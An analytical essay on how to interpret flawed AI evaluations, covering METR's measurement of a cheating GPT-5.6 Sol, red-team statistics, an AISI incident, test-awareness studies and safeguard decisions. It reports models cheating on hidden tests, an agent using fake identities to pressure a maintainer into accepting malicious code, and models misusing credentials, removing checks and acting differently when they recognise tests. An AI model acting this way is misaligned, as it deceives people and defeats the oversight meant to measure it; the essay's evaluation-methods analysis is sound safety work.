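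Sampling error widens the range. With 100 independent runs, the 95% interval is about 40% to 60% around the lower figure and about 61% to 79% around the upper one, so the honest pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 79%.

The difference between the lower and upper figures is the share of all runs that are rule-breaking passes. In CAISI's SWE-bench Verified logs, the shortcuts in the table could change the overall pass rate by only about 0.3 percentage points, so it hardly matters which figure is used. In its CVE-Bench logs, they could change it by 4.8 points.

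When the choice does matter, the best remedy is to close the loophole and repeat the affected runs. If the model then passes four of the 20, the estimate becomes 54%. Until someone does this, how to count those runs depends on the claim being made. CAISI suggests discarding rule-breaking runs when they are rare, and having the scoring system mark them as failures when they are common. Marking them as failures is sensible for comparing models, because no model gains by ignoring the rules. But a developer who wants to show that a model is below a danger threshold should use the highest estimate, 70%, unless repeated runs justify a lower one.

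### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had to make this choice in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In some runs, Sol extracted information about the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another task, it obtained hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

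According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR usually runs each task six times and uses keyword searches, language models and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but for Sol it published the results of all three treatments.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
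|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a far bigger difference than between 50% and 70%. The reason is that a time horizon has to be extrapolated from a curve when a model does well on even the longest tasks. Rearranging METR's curve gives the horizon *h* in terms of the success rate *p* on tasks of length *t*:

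*h* = *t* × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/*β*)

If *β* is 0.6, a model that passes 45% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours, while one that passes 85% has a horizon of about 288 hours. The difference between these estimates depends on very few runs. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. At six runs per task, that is 30 runs, and changing the verdict on 12 of them would move the pass rate by 40 percentage points. METR's actual calculation uses all the tasks, but its estimates of long horizons are still sensitive to a few verdicts because there are so few long tasks.

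METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have done any of those tasks honestly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this method puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. The other two numbers would put it ahead of both models. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for estimating the horizon, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as successes produced an estimate far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its test unreliable.

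METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours assumes that cheating counts as failure and doesn't include uncertainty about whether it should. Someone who saw only this standard result might take 40 hours as a reasonable upper limit on Sol's horizon, although both of the other estimates are well above it.

METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

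This evidence does not depend on how METR scored the cheating in its own test, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and cheating may have affected those too. The trend gives METR a prior expectation for a new model but would not reveal a sudden jump. The conclusion is more believable because the threshold is so high. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also claims that Sol was below the High threshold, the level beneath Critical. METR's conclusion does not confirm this stronger claim.

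OpenAI's power to review the report is another reason for some caution. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. It also warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found the cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour and would probably notice worse behaviour. METR would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Scores are similarly hard to interpret when reviewers detect fewer cheating runs, because the model may be solving more tasks honestly or reviewers may be accepting shortcuts they no longer recognise.

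METR has since broadened its evidence. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 included five selected tasks, one of which was a competition to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should reduce the need to extrapolate, though a loophole in one of them could still distort the result.

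### Claims that hold under every count

A flawed result can support a claim if the claim holds under every defensible way of counting. In the example with 100 runs, the claim that the model's honest pass rate is below 85% holds whether the 20 rule-breaking runs count as failures, successes or neither. It also holds after allowing for either the sampling error or the ten wasted runs on its own. The claim that the pass rate is above 60% depends on how the rule-breaking runs are counted, so the evaluator should not make it without repeating them.

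Under the rule, even METR's test of Sol supports the modest claim that Sol's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is longer than four hours. The claim holds under all three counts, and the lowest interval starts at five hours. This assumes that reviewers caught most of the cheating, since missed cases would make even the lowest estimate too high. The test doesn't support the claim that Sol has a shorter horizon than Mythos Preview, which METR put at 16 hours or more, because that claim holds under only one count.

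The right way to count these runs depends on the claim and on the evidence about the shortcuts. If the model fails when evaluators close the loophole and repeat the runs, the original runs should not count as successes for a claim about the intended skill. For a claim about a real attack, runs should not count as failures if the shortcut would work just as well in that attack. Evaluators should choose which counts to report before they see the scores, so that they cannot quietly drop one that gives an unwelcome result.

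The same rule applies to other choices in the analysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the human completion times behind METR's estimates were treated. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time estimate could also change if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, which the published data did not allow ErnestScribbler to test.

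## What red-team findings, failed searches and human trials support

A red team usually reports particular failures and no pass rate. A failure here means that the model, or a safeguard around it, did something the developer wanted to prevent, such as giving dangerous advice, not that the model was unable to do a task.

### What one failure proves

One verified failure proves that a failure of that kind is possible. This holds even if the red team searched carelessly or ran out of time, because a poor search can miss other failures without making the verified one less certain.

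One reason to doubt a reported failure is that the output may not have been harmful. Suppose an automated red team makes 10,000 attempts and a language model judges the results. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, it will report about ten failures even if the safeguards held every time. An answer that looks dangerous may also contain a mistake that only an expert would notice. Reading ten outputs takes little time, so a developer has little excuse for reporting a failure that no qualified person has checked.

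A real failure may also have occurred in a configuration that no user will encounter. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests of a model without its safeguards, which show what it could do if someone got past them, from tests of whether the safeguards work. In the paper's case study, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both correctly answered 70% to 75% of a set of questions on hazardous chemistry. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests based on those questions, and o1 with fewer than 15%. A dangerous answer from a model without safeguards is therefore evidence about what someone who stole the weights could get, and much weaker evidence about what an ordinary user could get.

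A single failure also doesn't show how often such failures happen. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives auditing agents a large computing budget to search for failures. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Because the agents deliberately steer models towards failure, models will usually fail much more often in these audits than in ordinary work.

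When developers observe a failure in real use, they don't have to wonder whether the scenario was realistic. OpenAI built tests from the failures of a long-running model it had deployed internally, and found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in production.

### An incident under permissive conditions

In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, in which seven models worked on two simulated networks. AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread across 10 of the runs.

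In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of any resulting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considers this the clearest example it has seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to.

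| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI calls the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", and one well-documented run is enough to support "possible" and "sustained". A rate is much harder to establish. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 21% of its runs, but most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. Another agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent and the usual confidence interval around 21% would be too narrow.

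The test conditions also differed from ordinary use, and each difference affects a different inference:

- AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block misuse. The result therefore applies more directly to developers' own staff and trusted testers, who may work without such filters, than to the public.
- The agents had open access to the internet. Many agents in ordinary use have this too, so it is a weaker reason to dismiss the result.
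- In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. This may have encouraged the behaviour, but it can't be the whole explanation, because agents also acted this way in runs where they had the instructions they needed.
- Nobody had specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. The test therefore can't show whether they would have disobeyed such an instruction.

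The incident supports the claim that a current model can deceive real people to complete a task when its safeguards are off and nobody has forbidden it. It doesn't support an estimate of how often a public product would do so, and AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Evaluators could repeat the task on an isolated copy of the internet services involved and restore the normal conditions one at a time. The public would have less to fear if the behaviour stopped once the filters were on, but if it continued despite a sound prompt and a plain prohibition, the permissive conditions would explain little of it.

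### When a search finds nothing

The other five models in AISI's test did nothing out of bounds in a combined 44 runs. If each had about nine runs, that is very little evidence that any one of them is safer than Mythos 5. A model that misbehaves 28% of the time would still have a 5% chance of showing no misbehavior in nine runs.

The calculation for clean transcripts also gives an upper limit on the success rate after any failed search. Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and sees none succeed. The team can say with 95% confidence that the chance of success per attempt is below 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer. If the team would have noticed only half of its successes, the limit doubles to about 2%.

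A limit of 1% is reassuring only if an attacker can't try many times. Three hundred attempts are far too few to rule out a rate of 0.1%, and at that rate someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of succeeding at least once. The table shows how likely an attacker would be to succeed if the true rate were equal to the limit.

| Clean attempts by the red team | Highest rate not ruled out | Chance of success in 100 tries | Chance of success in 1,000 tries |
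|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

These are the worst cases consistent with the search, and the true rate may be far lower. But a developer who wants to be 95% confident that an attacker has less than a 10% chance of succeeding needs about 28 red-team attempts, all unsuccessful, for every attempt the attacker will make (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9). Few red teams can make that many attempts if the attacker automates the work. Limiting how often a user can try, or banning accounts after a few suspicious requests, may lower the risk more than a longer search.

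The limit also assumes that the attempts resemble a real attacker's and are independent. If the 300 attempts are 30 variations on each of ten approaches, and the variations on an approach tend to work or fail together, the team has in effect made ten attempts and can conclude only that fewer than about 26% of such approaches work. Once one person finds an approach that works and publishes it, everyone else can copy it, so the average rate over past attempts is no longer a useful guide to how often later ones will succeed.

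### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it has recognised the test. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agent in its incident believed it was in a fictional scenario. The people it contacted were real, but what the agent believed affects what the incident implies about a model that knows its actions have consequences.

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters most for alignment evaluations, which test what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, that is little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A model may also behave badly in a simulation because it can tell that nobody will get hurt, which can make it look worse than it is.

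Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed each model transcripts of both kinds and asked it questions such as whether the exchange was for a practical purpose or an assessment. They calculated the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing would give 50%, and the results ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three closed developers did best in its family. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level in a few months.

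Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, because a model that has to be asked may never consider the question otherwise. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The choice of transcripts also affects the results, since all the models tended to see real conversations written by Claude models as more natural than those written by others, enough to change the rankings.

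Evaluators often check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized a test, but finding none is weak evidence that the model took the situation for real. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models of up to 49 billion parameters. All six had internal signals that distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversation, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The strength of the signal on a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. The low correlations may be partly due to a crude measure of the signal, and larger models may differ.

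It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high score on Li and colleagues' benchmark is therefore a reason to check whether a model's behaviour changed, but doesn't show that it did.

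Two studies from November 2026 did look for a change. The first, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), put two Anthropic models in an environment designed to tempt them into taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

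The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But the figures illustrate how much recognising a test can weaken the evidence from clean runs. A model that takes the shortcut 34% of the time when it doesn't recognise the test has only a 1.6% chance of ten clean runs in a row. If it recognises the test and the rate falls to 7%, that chance rises to 48%, so ten clean runs would be little evidence against the 34% rate.

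The second study, by OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, found the opposite effect. Infobae reports that they tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Every model did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though the models were far more likely to mention being tested during the test (57.0% to 83.7% of cases) than in real use (4.6% to 23.5%).

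The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts in which they guessed the purpose correctly, but in 22.8% of those in which they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their input. In that kind of test, ignoring the warning would have been right. Evaluators therefore can't correct for awareness by always adjusting scores in the same direction. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

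An evaluator can at least work out how much this effect could weaken a result. Suppose a model shows no misbehaviour in 300 test runs, but it recognised the test in 80% of them and would never misbehave when it did. Only 60 runs are then informative, and the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour in unrecognised situations rises from 1% to about 5%. The limit stays at 1% if recognition has no effect on behaviour, and there is no limit if the model recognised the test in every run. Running the same scenario with stronger and weaker hints that it is a test, as peralice did, helps to decide between these cases.

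### The dispute over alignment assessments

Experts disagree about how much this weakens developers' claims. In an early 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's alignment assessment. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR rated its agreement with that claim as "uncertain". Anthropic argued that it had largely dealt with the problem of the model recognising tests by generating new scenarios for each run. METR expected the model to recognise those as artificial too, and wanted a deeper study of whether recognition had changed the model's behaviour.

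METR also pointed to minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Such misses are direct evidence of how sensitive a search is. If users later report ten kinds of failure and the assessment had found only six, it probably catches about 60% of failures like those, and perhaps a smaller share of those that users overlook.

Despite these objections, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". One reason was that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Public use is a larger search for failures than most tests, and it takes place under real conditions. But people may notice only a small share of failures. If they notice one in 1,000, a million sessions without a reported failure provide only as much evidence as 1,000 closely watched ones, which rules out failure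 rates above about 0.3%. For failures that everyone would notice, the limit is far lower. METR's argument is therefore stronger for major incidents than for subtle sabotage.

Others drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same model. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model so often mentioned being tested. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and criticizes the developer for treating this as a footnote. Declining was reasonable if Apollo could not tell how the model would behave outside a test, but it is not evidence that the model is misaligned.

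*nostalgebraist's Shortform* criticises a developer for running the same tests on many versions of a model during training and using the results to guide the training. The released version is then almost guaranteed to pass most of those tests, whether or not it is aligned. A pass is nearly as likely from a badly aligned model as from a well aligned one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Tests that played no part in training or in choosing the version to release avoid this problem.

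Outside reviewers have begun to examine OpenAI's evaluations from inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Apollo has a longer project there, which, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, will check whether strong tests fail to elicit subversion and whether models have attempted it during internal use. Comparing test results with behaviour in internal use should be more informative than another round of tests alone. But thezvi objects that the reviewers have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

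### A trial with 153 novices

For claims about misuse, evaluators can avoid some of these problems by measuring what people achieve with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that represent parts of making a virus. Hong and colleagues randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The people who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

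The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed them. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times what it would be without them.

So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

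The nine people who finished still provide some evidence. If the models made no difference, each finisher was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four had used models is about 25%. If access doubled the odds of success, we would expect about two-thirds of the finishers to be model users, and the chance of exactly four is about 10%. The likelihood ratio for a doubling compared with no effect is therefore 0.4. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the trial would lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to 29%, which is far from ruling it out.

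Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This estimate is for a single hypothetical task, not for the whole process. They chose the analysis after seeing the results, which is a reason to trust it less than the main outcome, although the other models they tried gave similar pooled estimates.

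The results on partial progress also fit a modest benefit better than none. The group with language models did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, and had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The steps within a task are not independent, since nobody can complete a late step without the early ones, so 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems.

The trial is good evidence that novices with mid-2025 models rarely completed this work within eight weeks, since only 5.2% did, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%. It is also good evidence against a very large effect from the models, such as a tenfold increase in the completion rate. It is weak evidence that the models didn't help, and the pooled analysis suggests that they did. The trial also shows that novices can complete the core tasks without a teacher, because nine did, five of them without a language model.

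The trial could overstate or understate how much models would help in a real attempt. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one process, so the real work would be harder. But they had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the group with access never uploaded an image to one. Better training might have helped, though the people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at the one task the team could check. Safety filters were off, so they don't explain the small effect.

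The trial also makes high scores on written tests weaker evidence of practical danger. Language models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet novices with access to them did little better in the laboratory than novices without it, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This supports the view of Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, that a model can pass a test of biological knowledge without being much help to a novice.

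The result cannot support a claim that 2026 models are safe in this respect. Hong and colleagues say it may not be an appropriate worst-case estimate, since models, tools and users' skills keep improving. A new trial would also have to be larger or use easier tasks. If about 6.6% of the comparison group succeeded again, each group would need more than 400 people to give a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

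## Combining flawed results, deciding and reporting

A developer usually has several test results for a model, each with known flaws, and has to decide what they imply together. A second flawed result can be nearly as informative as the first or add very little, depending on whether the same fault could have affected both.

### Two failures with one harness

In the cyber example, the model's failure with a possibly inadequate harness lowered the chance that it was capable from 30% to 16%. Suppose the model then fails a second test of the same skill that has the same error rates.

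If another team built the second harness, and a fault in one harness doesn't change the chance of a fault in the other, the evaluator can apply the likelihood ratio of 0.43 again. The odds that the model is capable then fall from 0.18 to 0.08, which is a probability of 7%.

If both tests used one harness, it was either adequate for both or inadequate for both. The probability that a capable model fails twice is then

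0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33

An incapable model fails twice with probability 0.98², or 0.96. The likelihood ratio for the two failures together is 0.34, which leaves a 13% chance that the model is capable. The second failure adds little evidence because, if the model is capable, there is an 86% chance that the harness caused the first failure, and the same harness would probably make it fail again.

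| Failed tests | Chance the model is capable, separate harnesses | Chance the model is capable, one harness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 7% | 13% |
| 3 | 3% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 10% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 7% |

Ten failures with one harness therefore provide about as much evidence as two with separate harnesses. Even this comparison relies on a favorable assumption, that a capable model sometimes succeeds with an inadequate harness. If the harness lacks a tool that the attack requires, even a capable model always fails, and no number of failures can bring the chance much below 15%.

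Leaked answers have the same effect on passes. In the earlier example, one pass on a test that may have leaked left the evaluator 67% sure that the model was capable. A second pass raises this to 91% if the two tests could only have leaked separately, but only to 74% if one leak would have exposed both.

Some flaws affect every test a developer could run. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a capable model would deliberately fail every test of a dangerous skill. If the developer initially puts the chance that the model is capable at 30%, failed tests can't lower that estimate below about 2%, no matter how many there are or how much their harnesses differ.

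Shared flaws are easy to overlook when the tests have different names. Two outside teams may use the same open-source harness, and two benchmarks may take their questions from one public database. Evaluators should therefore ask what single fault could explain both results in each pair. If they can't tell whether the two harnesses share a fault, they can average over the possibilities. If there is a 50% chance that any fault in one harness is also in the other, the model's second failure leaves a 10% chance that it is capable.

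### Claims that all have to hold

An argument that a model is safe usually depends on several claims, and doubts about them add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues worked through a small part of a cyber safety case, the claim that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five, and they take the model offline within one more. Each of the three needs a side-claim that its evidence is adequate, and a fourth side-claim is that the three together are enough, which makes seven components in total.

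Barrett and colleagues calculated the overall confidence in two ways. The first multiplies the seven probabilities, which assumes that they are independent. The second adds up the doubts and subtracts them from 1:

overall confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *p*₇)]

For overall confidence to reach 95%, each of the seven components needs about 99.3% by either method (0.95^(1/7) = 0.9927, and 1 − 0.05/7 = 0.9929). Barrett and colleagues expect developers to find that level extremely difficult to reach, and the fragment is only part of a much larger case.

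They also give reasons not to treat the figure as a fixed requirement. The claims are probably not independent, since the same staff and budget may support monitoring, updating and shutdown. The formulas also lower the total for each extra claim, even when that claim makes the argument more careful, and don't raise it when different types of evidence support the same claim.

Barrett and colleagues say that both methods assume independence, but the second gives a valid lower bound on the chance that all the claims are true even without it, because the chance that at least one claim is false cannot exceed the sum of each claim's chance of being false. If each of the seven claims is 95% likely, the chance that all are true is 70% if they are independent. It could be as low as 65% if no two can be false together, or as high as 95% if they are all true or all false together. Shared causes can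 therefore strengthen an argument in which every claim has to hold, although they weaken repeated tests of one claim.

The same arithmetic applies when a model fails a capability test. Suppose a developer is 90% sure of each of four assumptions: the harness was adequate, the model tried, the proxy was no harder than the real attack, and the testers outdid any likely attacker. If the assumptions are independent, the developer can be only 66% sure that all four hold.

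An incapable model is still incapable when the argument about it fails, so a 34% chance that the argument fails is not a 34% chance that the model is dangerous. If a sound argument would prove the model incapable, and a failed one would return the developer to its starting view that there is a 70% chance the model is incapable, the developer's overall confidence that the model is incapable is 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.70, or about 90%.

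### When to add safeguards

Whether 90% is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the model is capable, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *L* the loss they would prevent if it is. Without safeguards, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With them, the developer pays *C*. Safeguards are therefore worth adding when

*p* > *C* / *L*

Engineers use similar rules to decide whether to approve a manufacturing process. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives one that approves a process only if its chance of failure is no more than the cost of a false rejection divided by the sum of the costs of a false rejection and a false acceptance. In the AI case, a false rejection means paying *C* for safeguards that an incapable model didn't need. A false acceptance means suffering *L* but saving *C*, a net cost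 of *L* − *C*. The two costs add up to *L*, so both rules set the threshold at *C*/*L*.

If the safeguards cost a tenth of the loss they prevent, the developer should add them when the chance that the model is capable exceeds 10%. That chance is 4% after the model fails a sound test, so the safeguards aren't needed. It is 16% after a failure with the possibly inadequate harness, so they are. After two failures, the chance is 7% if the harnesses were separate and 13% if the same one was used twice, so the developer should add safeguards only in the second case.

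The loss has to include harm to other people. A developer that would bear only a tenth of the damage from a cyberattack might compare *C* with *L*/10. If *C* is a tenth of *L*, the two are equal, so the developer would not add safeguards unless it was certain that the model was capable. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask how a developer set its threshold.

For the worst harms, the ratio may be too small for any single test to clear the model. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost of the safeguards, the threshold is 0.1%. In the example, a model would have to fail three sound tests, with independent chance errors, to get below that. A developer in this position may do better to assume the model is capable and put its effort into safeguards.

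A developer can also adopt only some of the safeguards. Suppose restricting who can use the model would prevent half the loss for a tenth of *C*. At the original ratio, that is worth doing whenever the chance that the model is capable exceeds 2%, so it would be justified even after a failure on the sound test. The remaining safeguards would cost 0.9*C* and prevent a further 5*C*, so they are worth adding only above 18%. At 16%, the developer should only restrict access. The simple rule gave a different answer because it allowed only all of the safeguards or none.

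Nobody can measure the ratio precisely, and a company that wants to release a model can easily convince itself that a convenient value is right. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends that evaluators agree on capability thresholds when they design a test, instead of debating them during the evaluation. The same advice applies to the costs used to set the threshold.

### What a rerun is worth

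At 16%, the developer would add safeguards, but they would be unnecessary in about 84% of such cases. The developer could avoid much of that waste if the evaluator reran the test with a harness known to be adequate and the developer added safeguards only if the model passed.

The model passes with a probability of 15.7%, in which case the developer adds safeguards at a cost of *C*. If it fails, the chance that it is capable falls to about 2%, and the developer goes without safeguards. The chance that the model is capable but fails is 1.6%, so the expected loss is 0.016 × 10*C*, or 0.16*C*. The total expected cost is about 0.31*C*, compared with *C* if the developer adds safeguards without a rerun, so the rerun is worth up to about 0.7*C*.

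This figure assumes that the rerun is sound, that chance errors in the two tests are independent, that the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, and that waiting costs nothing. The cost of the test and of any delay must be subtracted from the 0.7*C*. If the developer has already built the safeguards, the rerun can save only the cost of keeping them running.

| Further check | Chance the model is capable if the news is good | Most the check is worth |
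|---|---|---|
| Rerun with an adequate harness | 2% | 0.7*C* |
| Transcripts that settle whether the first harness was adequate | 4% | 0.3*C* |
| Rerun with a separate harness that is just as doubtful | 7% | 0.2*C* |
| Rerun with the same doubtful harness | 13% | Nothing |

The last check is worthless because it can't change the decision. The chance is still above 10% after a second failure and higher after a pass, so the developer adds safeguards either way. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) similarly concludes that, for AI agents deciding whether to revise a plan, diagnosis has value only when the answer could fall on either side of the threshold for acting. Total uncertainty does not determine how much a check is worth.

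A sound rerun can also be worthless if its result wouldn't change the decision. If the loss is 100 times the cost of the safeguards, the threshold is 1%, and a further failure would still leave the chance above it, at about 2%. The developer should then spend the money on the safeguards rather than the rerun.

### Keep, correct, bound, rerun or discard

An evaluator who has found a flaw can do one of five things with the result.

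| Treatment | When it is appropriate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The flaw could not have produced the result, or the decision is the same either way | A pass despite a poor harness |
| Correct | Someone has measured the direction and size of the error | A grader with known error rates |
| Bound | The direction is known but the size is not | Refused runs, counted first as failures and then as passes |
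| Rerun | The threshold lies within the remaining uncertainty, and a better test costs less than it is worth | The failed cyber test, at 16% |
| Discard | Capable and incapable models were about equally likely to produce the result | A task that nobody could have solved |

Bounds are usually the best place to start, because they take little work and are often enough to make the decision. If the threshold falls inside the bounds, a correction is worth the effort, provided the corrected score reflects the uncertainty in the error rates.

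Discarding a result returns the chance that the model is capable to 30%, where it stood before the test. That is above the 10% threshold, so a developer that discards its only failed test still has to add safeguards. Treating the lack of usable evidence as a reason to release the model without them would be a serious mistake.

Evaluators should also discard passes and failures by the same standard, and report how many of each they discarded.

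When there are too many doubts to investigate, Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with those that are most likely to prove correct and easiest to check. They also give more weight to doubts that would greatly reduce confidence in the main claim. Under their method, a claim counts as unsupported until someone has refuted each doubt or openly accepted it as a remaining risk. That rule is sensible for a written safety case, but the evidence still has some value while doubts remain.

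### Safeguards as a precaution

OpenAI has acted on inconclusive evidence more than once. It treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High" for biological and chemical risk without definitive evidence. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, describes the evidence at that point as preliminary.

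Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI now believed that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without step-by-step human guidance.

The precaution was justified in Astra's case, but one outcome is a poor test of the policy. A developer that adds safeguards whenever there is a 16% chance that a model is capable will add them unnecessarily about five times in six. The policy can still be right if the loss from omitting needed safeguards is ten times the cost of adding them. For the same reason, GPT-5-Thinking's "High" label could be reasonable even if the model turns out not to be dangerous.

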